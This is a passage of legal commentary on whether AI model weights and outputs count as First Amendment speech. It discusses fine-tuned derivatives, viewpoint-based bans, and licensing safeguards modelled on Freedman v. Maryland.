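One reply is that programmers can read Bernstein's code, while nobody can read billions of weights to learn what their developer thinks. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a model's outputs are not really messages from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT might call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. The article accepts, however, that some laws about AI models could be unconstitutional.

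Some derivatives may have a better claim to be speech than their base model does. Someone who fine-tunes a model on their own political essays to argue for their cause is much more like an author than a company that trained a model on most of the public web. A ban based on a model's ideology would be the hardest to defend, because it would single out a point of view. A restriction on a model that had failed a test of drug doses would be much easier to defend. Under strict scrutiny, the government would also have difficulty withdrawing a whole model family if it could test the suspect models individually.

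Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system. These protections might resemble the rules for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected, to go to court if it wanted to ban the film, and to get a prompt decision. If similar rules applied to AI models, a government could still suspend a hundred siblings of a harmful model, but it would soon have to show a judge why each suspension should continue.
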